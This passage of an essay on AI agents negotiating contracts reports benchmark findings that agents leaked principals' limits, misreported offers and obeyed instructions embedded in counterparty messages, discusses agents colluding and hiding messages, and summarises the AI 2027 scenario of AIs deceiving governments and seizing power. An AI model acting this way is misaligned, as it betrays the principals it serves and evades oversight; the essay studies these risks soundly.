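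Most models were better at keeping to the principal's limit than at keeping it secret. They accepted terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of episodes but revealed it in 2% to 80%. Even the best model revealed its client's limit while negotiating a credit from an internet provider. The provider offered $140, and the agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they could agree on at least $145. They settled on $145. The agreement was within the client's mandate and she would understand it completely, but she would have to read the conversation to find out why she got nothing above her minimum.

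In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the principal still did better than her limit, so the 48% figure shouldn't be read as the share of principals who suffered a loss. The scripted counterparty also exploits every disclosure, but Liu notes that current language models often fail to use a limit they have learned. A human opponent might or might not use it.

The tests also didn't include the most capable commercial models. Liu used open models with up to 120 billion parameters and turned off or limited the reasoning they do before answering. Such reasoning helped the winner of the negotiation competition, so these figures may be a poor guide to how a leading company's best agent would perform in late 2026. Stronger agents might keep secrets better, but the benchmark can't show whether they do.

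Asking the principal for approval solved some of these problems. For one model, Liu added code that checked the agent's binding steps, which removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It didn't reduce disclosures, because it didn't check the agent's messages. A checklist of duties in the agent's instructions had no significant effect on faithful success.

Approval also depends on what the agent tells the principal. In 27% of episodes, agents using one model asked her to approve an amount that the counterparty hadn't offered. That model also struggled with the required message format, and no other model's rate exceeded 7%. Some of these requests may have concerned the agent's own next proposal rather than a misreported offer. If the shopkeeper approves €2,000 because her agent says the landlord has offered it, her approval is informed only if that report is accurate.

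In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened her limit partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% satisfied the old limit but not the new one. For example, a shopkeeper who learns mid-negotiation that her takings have fallen might tell her agent to go no higher than €1,950, and it might still negotiate a price of €2,000. If the agent has authority to accept, she could be bound to pay more than her new limit.

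In the same benchmark, pressure from false deadlines and invented legal limits hardly changed how often agents breached their duties, but instructions embedded in the counterparty's message raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points. A human reader would probably be more susceptible to the pressure than to the embedded instructions.

### Why these results don't settle the question of hidden terms

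None of these experiments tested whether agents or people would notice a harmful clause planted in an agreement. Project Deal and Project Swap involved exchanges of simple objects, and ContractSim, the catering experiment, tested whether agents could agree on workable terms and keep to them. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates a larger market with agents for both buyers and sellers. It found that as the market grew, results worsened, and that manipulation emerged and speed became an advantage. Those are serious faults in a market, but they don't show whether an agent can follow three clauses that interact.

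Liu's embedded instructions are the nearest substitute, but they test whether an agent will obey a command in a message, mistaking the counterparty's words for its principal's. An agent that accepts the €1,900 lease may know who wrote it and what each clause says, and still fail to see what a missed deadline could cost. A model could therefore stop obeying embedded commands without getting any better at assessing leases.

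Researchers could use the lease to run the missing experiment. Because it is dangerous only when all three clauses are present, they could give some readers the full version and others a version with one clause removed, then ask what the tenant would owe if she missed the deadline and left early. If readers warn about only the full version, they have worked out how the clauses combine, whereas warnings about every version would mean they are reacting to the wording. With agents, the researchers would also have to record what each one told its principal, since an agent might notice the danger and accept the lease anyway because the rent was below the principal's limit.

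## Consent: who is bound by terms that no human read

Suppose the shopkeeper let her agent sign for her, and it took the lease at €1,900 with its three conditions. She misses the ten-day deadline, her shop fails, and the landlord asks for €72,504. She will probably reply that she never agreed to anything of the kind. Her reply rests on an argument with three premises:

- The landlord may hold her to terms only because she agreed to them.
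- She can agree to terms only if she had a fair chance to know them.
- A deal she could not have understood gave her no such chance.

If all of this is true, she doesn't owe the money. That conclusion depends largely on the word "only" in the opening premise. If agreement is just one of several reasons for holding people to terms, the landlord still can't appeal to her consent, but he may have another reason to hold her to them. For instance, he might have turned away two other tenants because her agent said yes.

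### What delegation does to the argument

People often sign things through lawyers and brokers, which makes it difficult to argue that terms bind only those who have read them. A client who authorises a broker to buy shares can't refuse to pay just because she never saw the order, and few people think that unjust. The seller can't know what she told the broker in private, so he has to go by what the broker does. Common-law courts treat contracts in general in a similar way, looking mainly at what each side appeared to accept. A client can therefore be bound by terms she did not agree to in her own mind.

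Delegation also changes what counts as a fair chance to know the terms. If the shopkeeper's solicitor reads the lease and she can ask him about it, she has had that chance, even if she couldn't have followed the lease alone. The premise about deals she could not have understood then applies only when nobody on her side could have understood them either. The rigged loan products would be an example, because perhaps no practical computation could reveal their flaws.

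So the simple version of the argument fails. But people accept delegation to humans partly because human agents can be held accountable. A solicitor who signed the €1,900 lease without warning his client might have to pay compensation, and his profession could discipline him. A principal can't sue a model, which has no money or licence to lose, yet the agents in Liu's tests often breached their basic duties to the principal.

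The shopkeeper may be able to sue the company behind the software. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that under American law software cannot be anyone's legal agent, because it is not a legal person, but a company that operates it for a customer might be. Such a company would owe her a fiduciary duty to act in her best interests. A court would look at how she set up the software and what terms of service she accepted, so her remedy may depend on terms that she also didn't read. Some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship, while other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors and avoid the higher standard.

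A private limit in her mandate may not protect her either. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an outsider can sometimes rely on powers that an agent reasonably seemed to have, and Stern and Greenwood point out that someone dealing with an AI agent may not know its actual instructions. If she finds out about the lease and moves in anyway, a court might decide that she approved it. Lawyers call this ratification too, although it happens after the deal.

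The consent argument is stronger if it rests on the mandate. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested in 1960 that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed and gives only "blanket assent" to the rest, on condition that they are not unreasonable and don't undermine what was discussed. If the same applied to an agreement negotiated by an agent, the shopkeeper would have agreed to a rent of up to €2,100 and the usual terms of a shop lease, but not to owe three years' rent for premises she had left. The landlord could hold her to most of the lease but would need a justification other than her consent to claim that rent.

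How much her consent covers then depends on how much she told the agent. The legal scholar L. H. Scholz, quoted in *Agentic commerce* by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, goes further and argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. That seems too strong. Clients also give human brokers vague instructions, and if vagueness always defeated the contract, nobody could safely deal with an agent without inspecting its mandate. A vague mandate more plausibly covers ordinary terms but not startling ones.

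A mandate also doesn't prevent bad deals that fall within its limits. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether the people in Project Deal had authorised each trade, since their agents worked from a brief interview. It suggests that the agent that bought a duplicate snowboard arguably exceeded its mandate. If the buyer asked for things he would like, the agent chose badly, but it is hard to see which limit it broke unless he had told it not to buy another snowboard.

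### The rules on attribution

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Section 14, in the version on the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* page). Every American state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so nobody can escape a contract by arguing that no human meant to make it at that moment.

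The same section covers a person who deals directly with a machine. She can form a contract, for example, by doing something she was free not to do, if she knows or has reason to know that it will make the machine complete the transaction.

A principal who leaves the buying to an agent loses a safeguard against mistakes. If a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated site, section 10 of the act lets her cancel, provided the site gave her no chance to correct the error. She must report the error promptly and return what she received without having benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right by contract, so he has a reason to add a confirmation screen. But the right covers only human errors. If her agent makes the same error, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

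Other countries can use the Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract cannot be denied validity solely because no person reviewed it. Article 6 applies the same principle to contracts written in computer code, and the guide acknowledges that a person without special expertise may be unable to read them.

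Article 7 then determines whose act the machine's output is. If the parties agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the output counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user need not have known what the system was doing, and she can't disown an output merely because it surprised her. The guide separates attribution from liability, so even if the lease was the shopkeeper's act, she may still be able to get out of it on other grounds, such as mistake.

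Countries can also choose to enact article 8, which covers unexpected automated actions. It stops a party from relying on an action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other didn't expect it.

The €1,900 lease would be an awkward case under article 8. The shopkeeper sent her agent to find a lease for less than €2,100, and it found one, so in one sense the agent did what she expected, but she didn't expect the effect of the terms. The guide helps her somewhat, because it records a view from the drafting sessions that "unexpected" refers to outcomes a party would not have accepted, or would have accepted only on fundamentally different terms. She would still have to show that the landlord knew or should have known that she didn't expect this. If his own agent came up with the three clauses by trial and error, he may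 not have known. Article 8 also applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a landlord could exclude it with another clause that she doesn't notice.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

The leading judgment on contracts that no human reviewed concerns a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, a Singapore company. Quoine also supplied about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, the standing offers that let other people buy and sell. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that made those offers. The program could no longer receive outside prices and stopped placing new orders, so over the next six days the offers on the exchange ran out.

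On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining offers that two traders could no longer cover what they had borrowed. To repay their loans, it bought the currency ether on their behalf at the best price available. By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given its software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades.

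Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms described filled orders as irreversible. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal sided with B2C2 on the contract claim. Neither side had known that the trades would happen or at what price, but their choice to trade through algorithms was enough to form contracts.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. It may also fail if the other party only should have known but behaved unconscionably. When two programs trade at night, no person is aware of the trade as it happens. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he wrote the code that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant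 to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and chose the price mainly to keep his software running and protect his firm. Anything he or the firm learned between writing the code and the trades would also have counted, but they had learned nothing more. The majority added that the traders' mistake was in any case about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of a sale.

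One of the judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. B2C2 had answered that question the next morning, when Boonen sent an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he saw no harm to B2C2 or to any third party in undoing the trades.

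The majority's rule is more predictable, and it lets the parties protect themselves. The judges noted that the traders had chosen not to bargain for a right to review or confirm the contracts that the algorithms produced. A principal who wants to review her deals before they bind her can bargain for that right, but under this reasoning she shouldn't expect a court to grant it afterwards.

It is much less clear how the rule applies to AI agents. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that the software in the case was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so the programmer's thoughts could stand in for those of the parties. But a language model's developers have never thought about the shopkeeper's lease, and she has never thought about its renewal clause. A court may therefore find that no one had the knowledge that the doctrine of mistake requires. UNCITRAL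 considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

A landlord who learned what his agent's lease did to one tenant but let the agent keep offering it would be in a worse position. The majority said it would be wrong to ignore such later knowledge. Even so, his next tenant might have to show that she was mistaken about a term itself, not just about its consequences.

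Mance's approach would help more people, but perhaps not the tenant. Any trader can see that something has gone wrong when a price is 250 times too high. The €1,900 lease saves her money 95 times out of 100, so a reasonable landlord could look at it without suspecting an error.

### Terms that someone has to point out

Courts have long held that people who sign a contract without reading it are usually bound by it. In the English case of L'Estrange v Graucob (1934), a café owner who had bought a faulty cigarette machine lost her claim because of small print on a form she had signed but not read. This rule is often called the duty to read, though the only consequence of not reading is that signers can't use their ignorance as an excuse.

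Courts expect more of the party who wrote the terms when the other side has not signed them, and the harsher a term is, the more that party must do to draw attention to it. In Interfoto v Stiletto, another English case, an advertising agency kept 47 transparencies two weeks too long and received a bill for £3,783.50 from the photo library that had lent them. The delivery note mentioned the daily charge, but the Court of Appeal held that the library had not done enough to point out such an onerous term, and allowed it only £3.50 per transparency per week.

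Quoine met a version of the same rule. It argued that a risk notice on its website had given it the power to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The notice looked like a summary of the dangers of trading, and the company had posted it without telling users that it changed their contract. The contract did allow Quoine to change terms "with or without providing notice". The judges nevertheless held that users needed a reasonable means of knowing that a term had changed, and what the change was, so that they could decide whether to stay. (They added that the clause would not have covered these trades anyway.)

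AI agents undermine the reasoning behind these rules. Bold type and red ink help draw a tired person's attention to a term, but an agent can process page 41 as thoroughly as page 1. If the agent's reading counts as the shopkeeper's, the landlord has given her notice of everything he sent it. A court that treated the agent like a solicitor might well reach that conclusion, since the law generally assumes that clients know what their representatives learned while acting for them. The special-notice rule would then protect only people who make their agreements without an agent.

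That would be a mistake, because the rule is meant to let a person decide whether to accept a harsh term, and she can't decide if her agent reads the term and doesn't tell her. The landlord gains little from the agent's silence if it leads to a lawsuit. A court could preserve the rule's purpose by asking whether the warning was in a form that the agent would be likely to pass on to her.

American law has a rule that depends less on who did the reading. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of case law, excludes a term from a standard form if the party relying on it had reason to believe that the other party would have refused the deal if she had known about the term. Courts have applied this rule mostly in insurance cases. The test is what the landlord had reason to believe about the tenant, so it would work the same way if her agent had read every word. But this rule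 too doesn't help a tenant whose landlord doesn't understand his own lease.

### Being able to work out the consequences

European consumer law comes closest to requiring that agreements be understandable. In *Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai v OTP Jelzálogbank Zrt* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Hungarian couple's mortgage, which was denominated in a foreign currency. The bank used its buying rate to calculate what the couple had borrowed and its selling rate to calculate what they had to repay.

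Suppose a bank makes a loan in francs but pays it out and collects repayments in forints. One clause converts the payout at the bank's buying rate, 150 forints per franc, and another converts repayments at its selling rate, 153. A customer who receives 15 million forints owes 100,000 francs. Repaying the loan that same afternoon would cost her 15.3 million forints, even though the exchange rate hadn't moved. Each clause is easy to read, but a reader has to combine them to find the extra 300,000 forints.

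EU law requires terms in consumer contracts to be in plain, intelligible language. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, besides being grammatically correct, a loan contract had to explain how its currency conversion worked and how the conversion related to the loan's other terms, so that the consumer could evaluate "the economic consequences for him which derive from it" (text of the ruling published by Housing Rights Watch, 2014). In a press release on a later ruling about foreign-currency loans, the Court added that an average consumer must be able to know that her currency might fall and to assess the potentially significant effects on what she owes.

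The part about the relationship between terms matters most for layered conditions. If the three-clause lease were for a flat, a court could ask whether the landlord had explained that a rent rise of €114 a month triggers a three-year renewal. The ruling has no list of situations and no pass mark, but it covers the combined effects of the terms, as a test of legibility would.

Courts normally may not review the price or main subject of a consumer contract for fairness unless the term fails this standard of plain and intelligible language. Even then, the judge must find the term unfair before cancelling it. The standard doesn't protect the shopkeeper, because she is renting for her business. The company that lost money on the interest-rate swap was also a business, but it won because the bank had been its adviser.

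Consumers who use agents could also lose the directive's protection in a less obvious way, because it covers only terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. A consumer who accepts a bank's printed conditions clearly hasn't negotiated them. But if her agent gets the notice period in the renewal clause changed from ten days to twelve, the bank could argue that the clause was individually negotiated and that the directive no longer applies to it. If that argument succeeded, she would have less protection because her agent had bargained for her, even though she knew no more about the clause than before.

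It is also unclear who must be able to evaluate the consequences. If it is enough that the consumer's agent can, a bank could write conditions that only machines can follow. If the test remains whether the average human consumer can, the bank must still explain the loan so that she can follow it, whatever software she uses. The second reading better fits the wording of the ruling, which refers to the consumer's own ability to evaluate the contract. UNCITRAL doesn't settle the question, and its guide leaves national rules on unfair terms in place even for contracts in code.

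### Where consumer law stood in late 2026

European lawyers have begun to write rules for these situations. In 2025, the European Law Institute, an association of scholars and practitioners, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that companies could put into their own agreements, though the institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft. Such terms could matter a good deal because the UN model law lets the parties' agreement override its default rules on attribution and on unexpected actions. They would help a small business most if they became standard, so that it didn't have to negotiate them each time.

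The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of the year. The preparatory work concentrated on manipulative design, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. A shopper's agent might be unaffected by a flashing countdown and still accept such a subscription, so rules about screen design will not cover every mistake an agent can make.

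Consumer authorities in Britain and the United States can apply their general powers to shopping agents. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In Britain, a price term is exempt from a fairness review only if it is transparent and so prominent that an average consumer would be aware of it. Both tests were written for human shoppers. A seller could argue that any charge is avoidable if the shopper's agent could have found it in a second, and the argument would get stronger as agents improve.

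### The objection that nobody reads contracts anyway

People often accept contracts without reading them, so it may seem misplaced to worry about whether they understand the ones their AI agents negotiate. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. If consent required knowing the terms, hardly anyone would have consented to the licences for the software on their computer.

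The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure has failed in fields from lending to medicine, because people face too many disclosures, find them hard to use and often don't want to make decisions by reading them. On this view, an agent that doesn't tell its principal what the terms say leaves her no worse off than she was.

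A partial answer to the consent argument is that consent requires a fair chance to know the terms. Someone who ignores a licence could have opened it, whereas a tenant whose agent signed before she saw the lease had no such chance. But Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the licence, since opening it was very easy. An opportunity that no sensible person would take up means little, so a principal whose agent gives her sixty pages to approve is hardly better off than one who never sees them.

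Economists have a different reply, which doesn't depend on every customer reading the terms. Schwartz and Wilde argued in 1979 that a few informed buyers can protect the rest. This argument fails for charges that informed buyers can avoid, like those in the hotel example, but it could work for a clause that drives them away. Suppose a harsh clause earns a seller €5 from each customer who doesn't read it, while each customer who does read it goes elsewhere, costing the seller €40 in profit. The seller does better without the clause if more than one customer in nine reads it. With 10,000 customers and 20 readers, the clause costs the seller €800 and brings in €49,900.

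At the reading rates Bakos and colleagues observed, readers would push the seller to keep terms fair only if losing one reader cost him hundreds of times what he gained from each buyer who didn't read. Their data come from software licences, where little is usually at stake, and people may read a lease more carefully. Some buyers also learn about bad terms from reviews or the news. Still, the figures don't support the idea that readers already keep ordinary online contracts fair. Agents that read for their principals could raise the share of readers far above one in nine if they pass on what they find.

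Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest against laws that only require a company to provide more text. It has less force against rules that let a court remove an unfair term, which protect even people who read nothing. Those rules are arguably a large part of why people can safely ignore so many contracts. A shopper who skips a licence relies on thousands of others having accepted the same one, and on the chance that a court, a journalist or a regulator has already looked at it.

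No other tenant has signed a lease that two agents have just written for one shop, and no court has interpreted it. If the shopkeeper objects to a term, the landlord loses at most one tenant. The evidence on unread contracts comes from standard forms, so it doesn't show that people can safely ignore terms that exist only in their own lease.

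## Trust between the parties, from business deals to treaties

A shopkeeper with a unique lease can't learn from other tenants how it works in practice. For the next three years, she has to rely on the landlord to do what the lease requires and on her agent to have explained those requirements correctly. Her trust in each of them is warranted if it roughly matches how reliable they are.

Suppose a landlord must repair the boiler, and a week without heating would cost his tenant €1,500 in lost trade. She can avoid that loss by buying a spare heater for €200, which is worthwhile if the chance of a prompt repair is below about 87%. If that chance is 95% and she buys the heater, she trusts him too little and wastes money. She trusts him too much if the chance is 70% and she doesn't buy it.

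Her agent's reliability matters as well. If the landlord carries out 90% of the repairs he owes, and she is sure that the boiler is his responsibility, she doesn't need the heater. But if there is a 10% chance that her agent was wrong about whose responsibility it is, the chance of a repair falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and she should buy the heater. If she could work out from the lease who is responsible, she would have to rely only on the landlord.

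### Noticing a breach, and being known to notice

A tenant who understands her lease also gives the landlord a reason to be reliable. Suppose skipping a boiler repair saves him €600, but costs him €1,000 in withheld rent and legal fees if she realises that he has broken the lease. He is better off making the repair only if the chance that she realises is above 60%. If she thinks the boiler is her own responsibility, she won't realise, and he saves money by skipping the repair.

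A tenant who understands her lease can check whether the landlord is keeping it only in matters she can observe. She will notice a cold radiator, but if the lease requires him to insure the building, she can understand the clause and still not know whether he has paid the premium.

The 1978 Bonn summit is an encouraging example of clear promises in diplomacy. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices by the end of 1980. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) reports that the countries carried out virtually all of the package. The agreement had no conditions to protect a country if another broke its promise, yet Germany and Japan did their part more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices. The negotiators seem to have assumed that a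 leader would keep any promise that was "clear and within his power".

The leaders at Bonn made clear promises, but they may have kept them for other reasons. Putnam points out that breaking them would have done serious political and diplomatic damage, and that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that the other countries were demanding. The leaders might have been less likely to keep a clear promise that nobody at home supported.

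The landlord also benefits from knowing that the shopkeeper understands the lease. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance she has misread it and will later contest it, which would cost him €3,000. To cover that risk, he would want about €8 more a month in rent over three years. Putnam describes a similar effect between governments, where a negotiator who doubts that the other side can deliver will ask for more in return, and may pretend to have doubts in order to get more.

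The landlord needs to know that she understands before he drops this surcharge. She could tell him in an email that she knows leaving early costs €12,000. It would then be hard for her to claim that the fee had surprised her, so she would be giving up a possible defence in exchange for a lower rent. A landlord who is counting on her ignorance won't welcome the email, and if he avoids confirming the figure, she has a reason to read the clause again.

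### Approving a deal knowingly

Sometimes the person who negotiates a deal needs approval from others. Putnam calls this a two-level game. At one level, negotiators bargain with each other, and at the other, each side's own people decide whether to ratify the result. He uses "ratify" broadly, to include a vote in parliament or a trade union's decision to cooperate with a policy. The people ratifying a deal can't amend it without reopening the talks, so in the end they can only accept or reject it.

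Putnam uses "win-set" for the set of agreements that a negotiator's people would approve. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes a deal more likely but weakens the negotiator, because the other side can push her to concede more. If the shopkeeper had a business partner who refused to pay more than €1,950, that would help her in the same way as giving her agent a false limit, with the same risk of no deal.

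This suggests that approving terms without understanding them can also weaken a person's bargaining position. If the shopkeeper will sign any lease below €2,100, her win-set includes every possible exit fee, and a landlord who knows this has no reason to have his agent offer a low one. If she could judge exit fees and the landlord knew it, his agent would have to offer one she would accept.

Informed approval also protects the other side from what Putnam calls involuntary defection, when a negotiator makes a promise in good faith but her own side doesn't keep it. American negotiators once agreed in trade talks to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, and Congress refused to approve the change. A café owner who approves a lease without realising that a good year could fix her rent permanently at €2,500 may also default in good faith, so her approval gives the landlord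 less security than he thinks.

People sometimes approve things they don't understand, and this can be sensible. Putnam quotes car workers who said they neither understood nor agreed with a profit-sharing plan from their union leader, Walter Reuther, but "if the Red Head wants it, I will go along". Reuther had a record they could judge, and they could vote him out. An agent may build up a record too, but its principal sees only the deals it brings her. In Putnam's model, a negotiator can also veto an agreement that his people would have approved, by declining to present it to them. President Woodrow Wilson did this in 1919, when he refused changes to the Treaty of Versailles that Britain and France could accept and that would probably have won it a majority at home. When an agent turns down a good lease, the refusal is even harder to detect, because its principal may never learn that the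 landlord offered it.

### What has been tested

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether people are more likely to accept or keep AI-negotiated agreements when they understand them. The nearest evidence comes from shopping. Law professors Bartholomew and Becher wrote in a newspaper that shoppers' trust and satisfaction decline when they can't understand the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations, but they cited no study for this. They also described an experiment in which people booking travel deliberately chose options that didn't match their stated preferences after hearing that their choices were predictable. That may show a wish for control more than for understanding. Recommending a product is also much simpler than agreeing on terms that last for years.

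A rise in acceptance would not necessarily be good. In Google's experiment with simplified texts, readers became more confident although more than half of their answers were still wrong. A useful experiment would include both fair leases and leases with a trap. Suppose people accept 70% of each kind without an explanation, but 80% of the fair leases and 30% of the traps with one. If the two kinds are equally common, the explanation lowers acceptance from 70% to 55%, yet it improves trust because trust now depends on whether the lease is fair.

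Understanding a contract doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep it either. The agents in the catering experiment often broke their contracts when they could have kept them. The argument that legibility builds trust therefore rests mainly on theory and on examples from human bargaining, some of which suggest the opposite.

### Wording that each side can read its own way

Diplomats sometimes choose wording because it is unclear. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which helped end three decades of conflict in Northern Ireland, committed the parties to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. It didn't settle whether the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to start disarming before Sinn Féin, the party linked to it, could join the government. Unionist supporters of the agreement could tell their voters that it did, and Sinn Féin could tell its voters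 that it didn't. In Putnam's terms, the vague sentence fell within both sides' win-sets, while a clear one might have fallen outside one of them.

The dispute over weapons came back. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government took office in December 1999, but Britain suspended it in February 2000 because of the deadlock, and the IRA didn't finish disarming until 2005. Still, the agreement survived, and many people would say that ending most of the killing was worth years of argument.

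This case is a counterexample to the idea that clearer agreements are always better, but it conflicts with legibility less than it seems to. Someone who knows that a text leaves a question open has understood it correctly. The leaders in Belfast knew the question was open, but any voter who thought it was settled misunderstood the agreement, so some of the approval gained through vagueness was uninformed.

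An agent could use the same technique to close a lease. If the two sides can't agree on who pays for the roof, the agents could agree that the landlord will keep the building "in good order." That may suit both sides if they know the question is open and prefer to argue about it later. But if the shopkeeper's agent tells her the matter is settled, she will count on the landlord for a repair he never meant to pay for. The two of them will also have less reason to keep talking than the parties in Northern Ireland did, because the landlord can find another tenant.

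### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended with a secret agreement. Officially, the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear missiles from Cuba in return for a vague American promise not to invade the island. But according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, President Kennedy had sent his brother Robert to agree with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. The Wilson Center reports that the two men spoke of doing this within "four or five months".

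Both leaders understood this deal. It traded the removal of one set of missiles for the removal of another by a rough date, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote privately to Kennedy to confirm it. He also knew that the American pledge had little military value. In his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes, he called it "symbolic" because the American missiles were already obsolete.

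In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti count only nine American officials who knew of the deal, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Italy's prime minister there was no deal, although his country also had to give up American missiles. McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, denied it to Congress. Two State Department officials who didn't know of the deal drafted a memorandum arguing against removing the missiles soon, and Rusk signed it even though he knew. The surviving participants didn't fully acknowledge the agreement until 1989.

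Secrecy may have made the deal possible. The American ambassador to Turkey had warned that the United States would lose much if the Turks thought it was trading away their interests to appease an enemy. In another case, which Putnam describes, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured exchanging arms for hostages, but talks collapsed as soon as the public heard about them. Many people would say the public was right to object in that case.

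The missile deal shows why it matters who doesn't know about a secret term. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each check whether the other had kept his word. The people who lost out were outsiders such as Turkey's defence minister, who discussed the missiles in his country with McNamara in December 1962 without knowing that Washington had already promised to remove them. If the negotiators had hidden a term from Kennedy, he could have broken the agreement without realising it, or kept it without knowing what he was giving up.

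This distinction is fairly clear for a company that keeps a contract from its competitors, but less clear for a government, because a president's principals are ultimately the citizens. American voters in 1964 could not judge Kennedy's party on a deal they didn't know existed.

### Why treaties go on a public register

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register every treaty with the UN Secretariat, which then publishes it. A state can't invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The rule grew out of opposition to the secret treaties made before and during the First World War, in which governments promised each other military support and other people's territory, often without telling their own parliaments. President Wilson called for "open covenants of peace", and the Covenant of the League of Nations went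 further than the UN Charter by declaring that no treaty was binding until it was registered.

The UN's version of the registration rule leaves an unregistered treaty in force between the parties but makes it harder to enforce. If Kennedy had kept the missiles in Turkey, Khrushchev could hardly have taken the matter to the International Court, even if a spoken pledge counted as a treaty. The rule therefore gives states a reason to publish their agreements, which lets other countries and the states' own citizens read the terms.

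But registration makes only the text public. If software enforces a treaty, any government can read the treaty and still not know what the software will do.

### Negotiators who help each other

Human negotiators do more than carry messages for the people they represent. Putnam observes that negotiators on opposing sides are often "in collusion", since each wants the other to get the deal ratified. At Bonn, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately favoured and "let himself be pushed" into it by foreign governments. American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy invited foreign negotiators to put more pressure on the United States, hoping to outmanoeuvre their own colleagues. Whether this was disloyal depends on whether one thinks the officials served their country better than its official position did.

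AI agents could also favour each other, or the companies that make them, in a more ordinary way. Suppose the shopkeeper's and landlord's agents come from the same company, and their training has given them a slight bias towards terms that keep them in use. They add a clause that sends every notice, repair request and rent payment through the agents, for a fee of €40 a month from each side. Over three years this costs the two principals €2,880, more than a quarter of the €10,800 surplus from the lease. Both can read the clause and work out the cost, but each hears from a trusted agent that the arrangement is convenient, and neither faces an opponent with a reason to object. In ordinary bargaining, each principal has some idea of where to look for bad terms because they are usually good for the other side, but this clause is bad for both.

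Researchers who study groups of AI agents call cooperation between agents "collusion" when it harms the people the agents serve or outsiders. Agents can collude without planning to. In simulated markets, language models that set prices for competing sellers have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. In other experiments, models have passed hidden information to one another in ordinary-looking text, usually because researchers asked them to. These results show that agents can produce outcomes that look like collusion, and that some of the methods are hard to spot, but not that today's agents have lasting aims of their own that they would put into a contract.

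### A treaty between two AI systems

The fullest account of agents that do have such aims is fiction. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China race to build AI systems far more capable than any human. AI systems negotiate a treaty in both of the story's endings.

In the ending where the race continues, neither country's AI shares its government's aims. The two systems secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each then persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm themselves. In 2029, the AIs propose a way out in which both countries replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that would want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States swaps its chips. But the treaty is a compromise only between the AIs,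 and Consensus-1 inherits their aims. It waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone.

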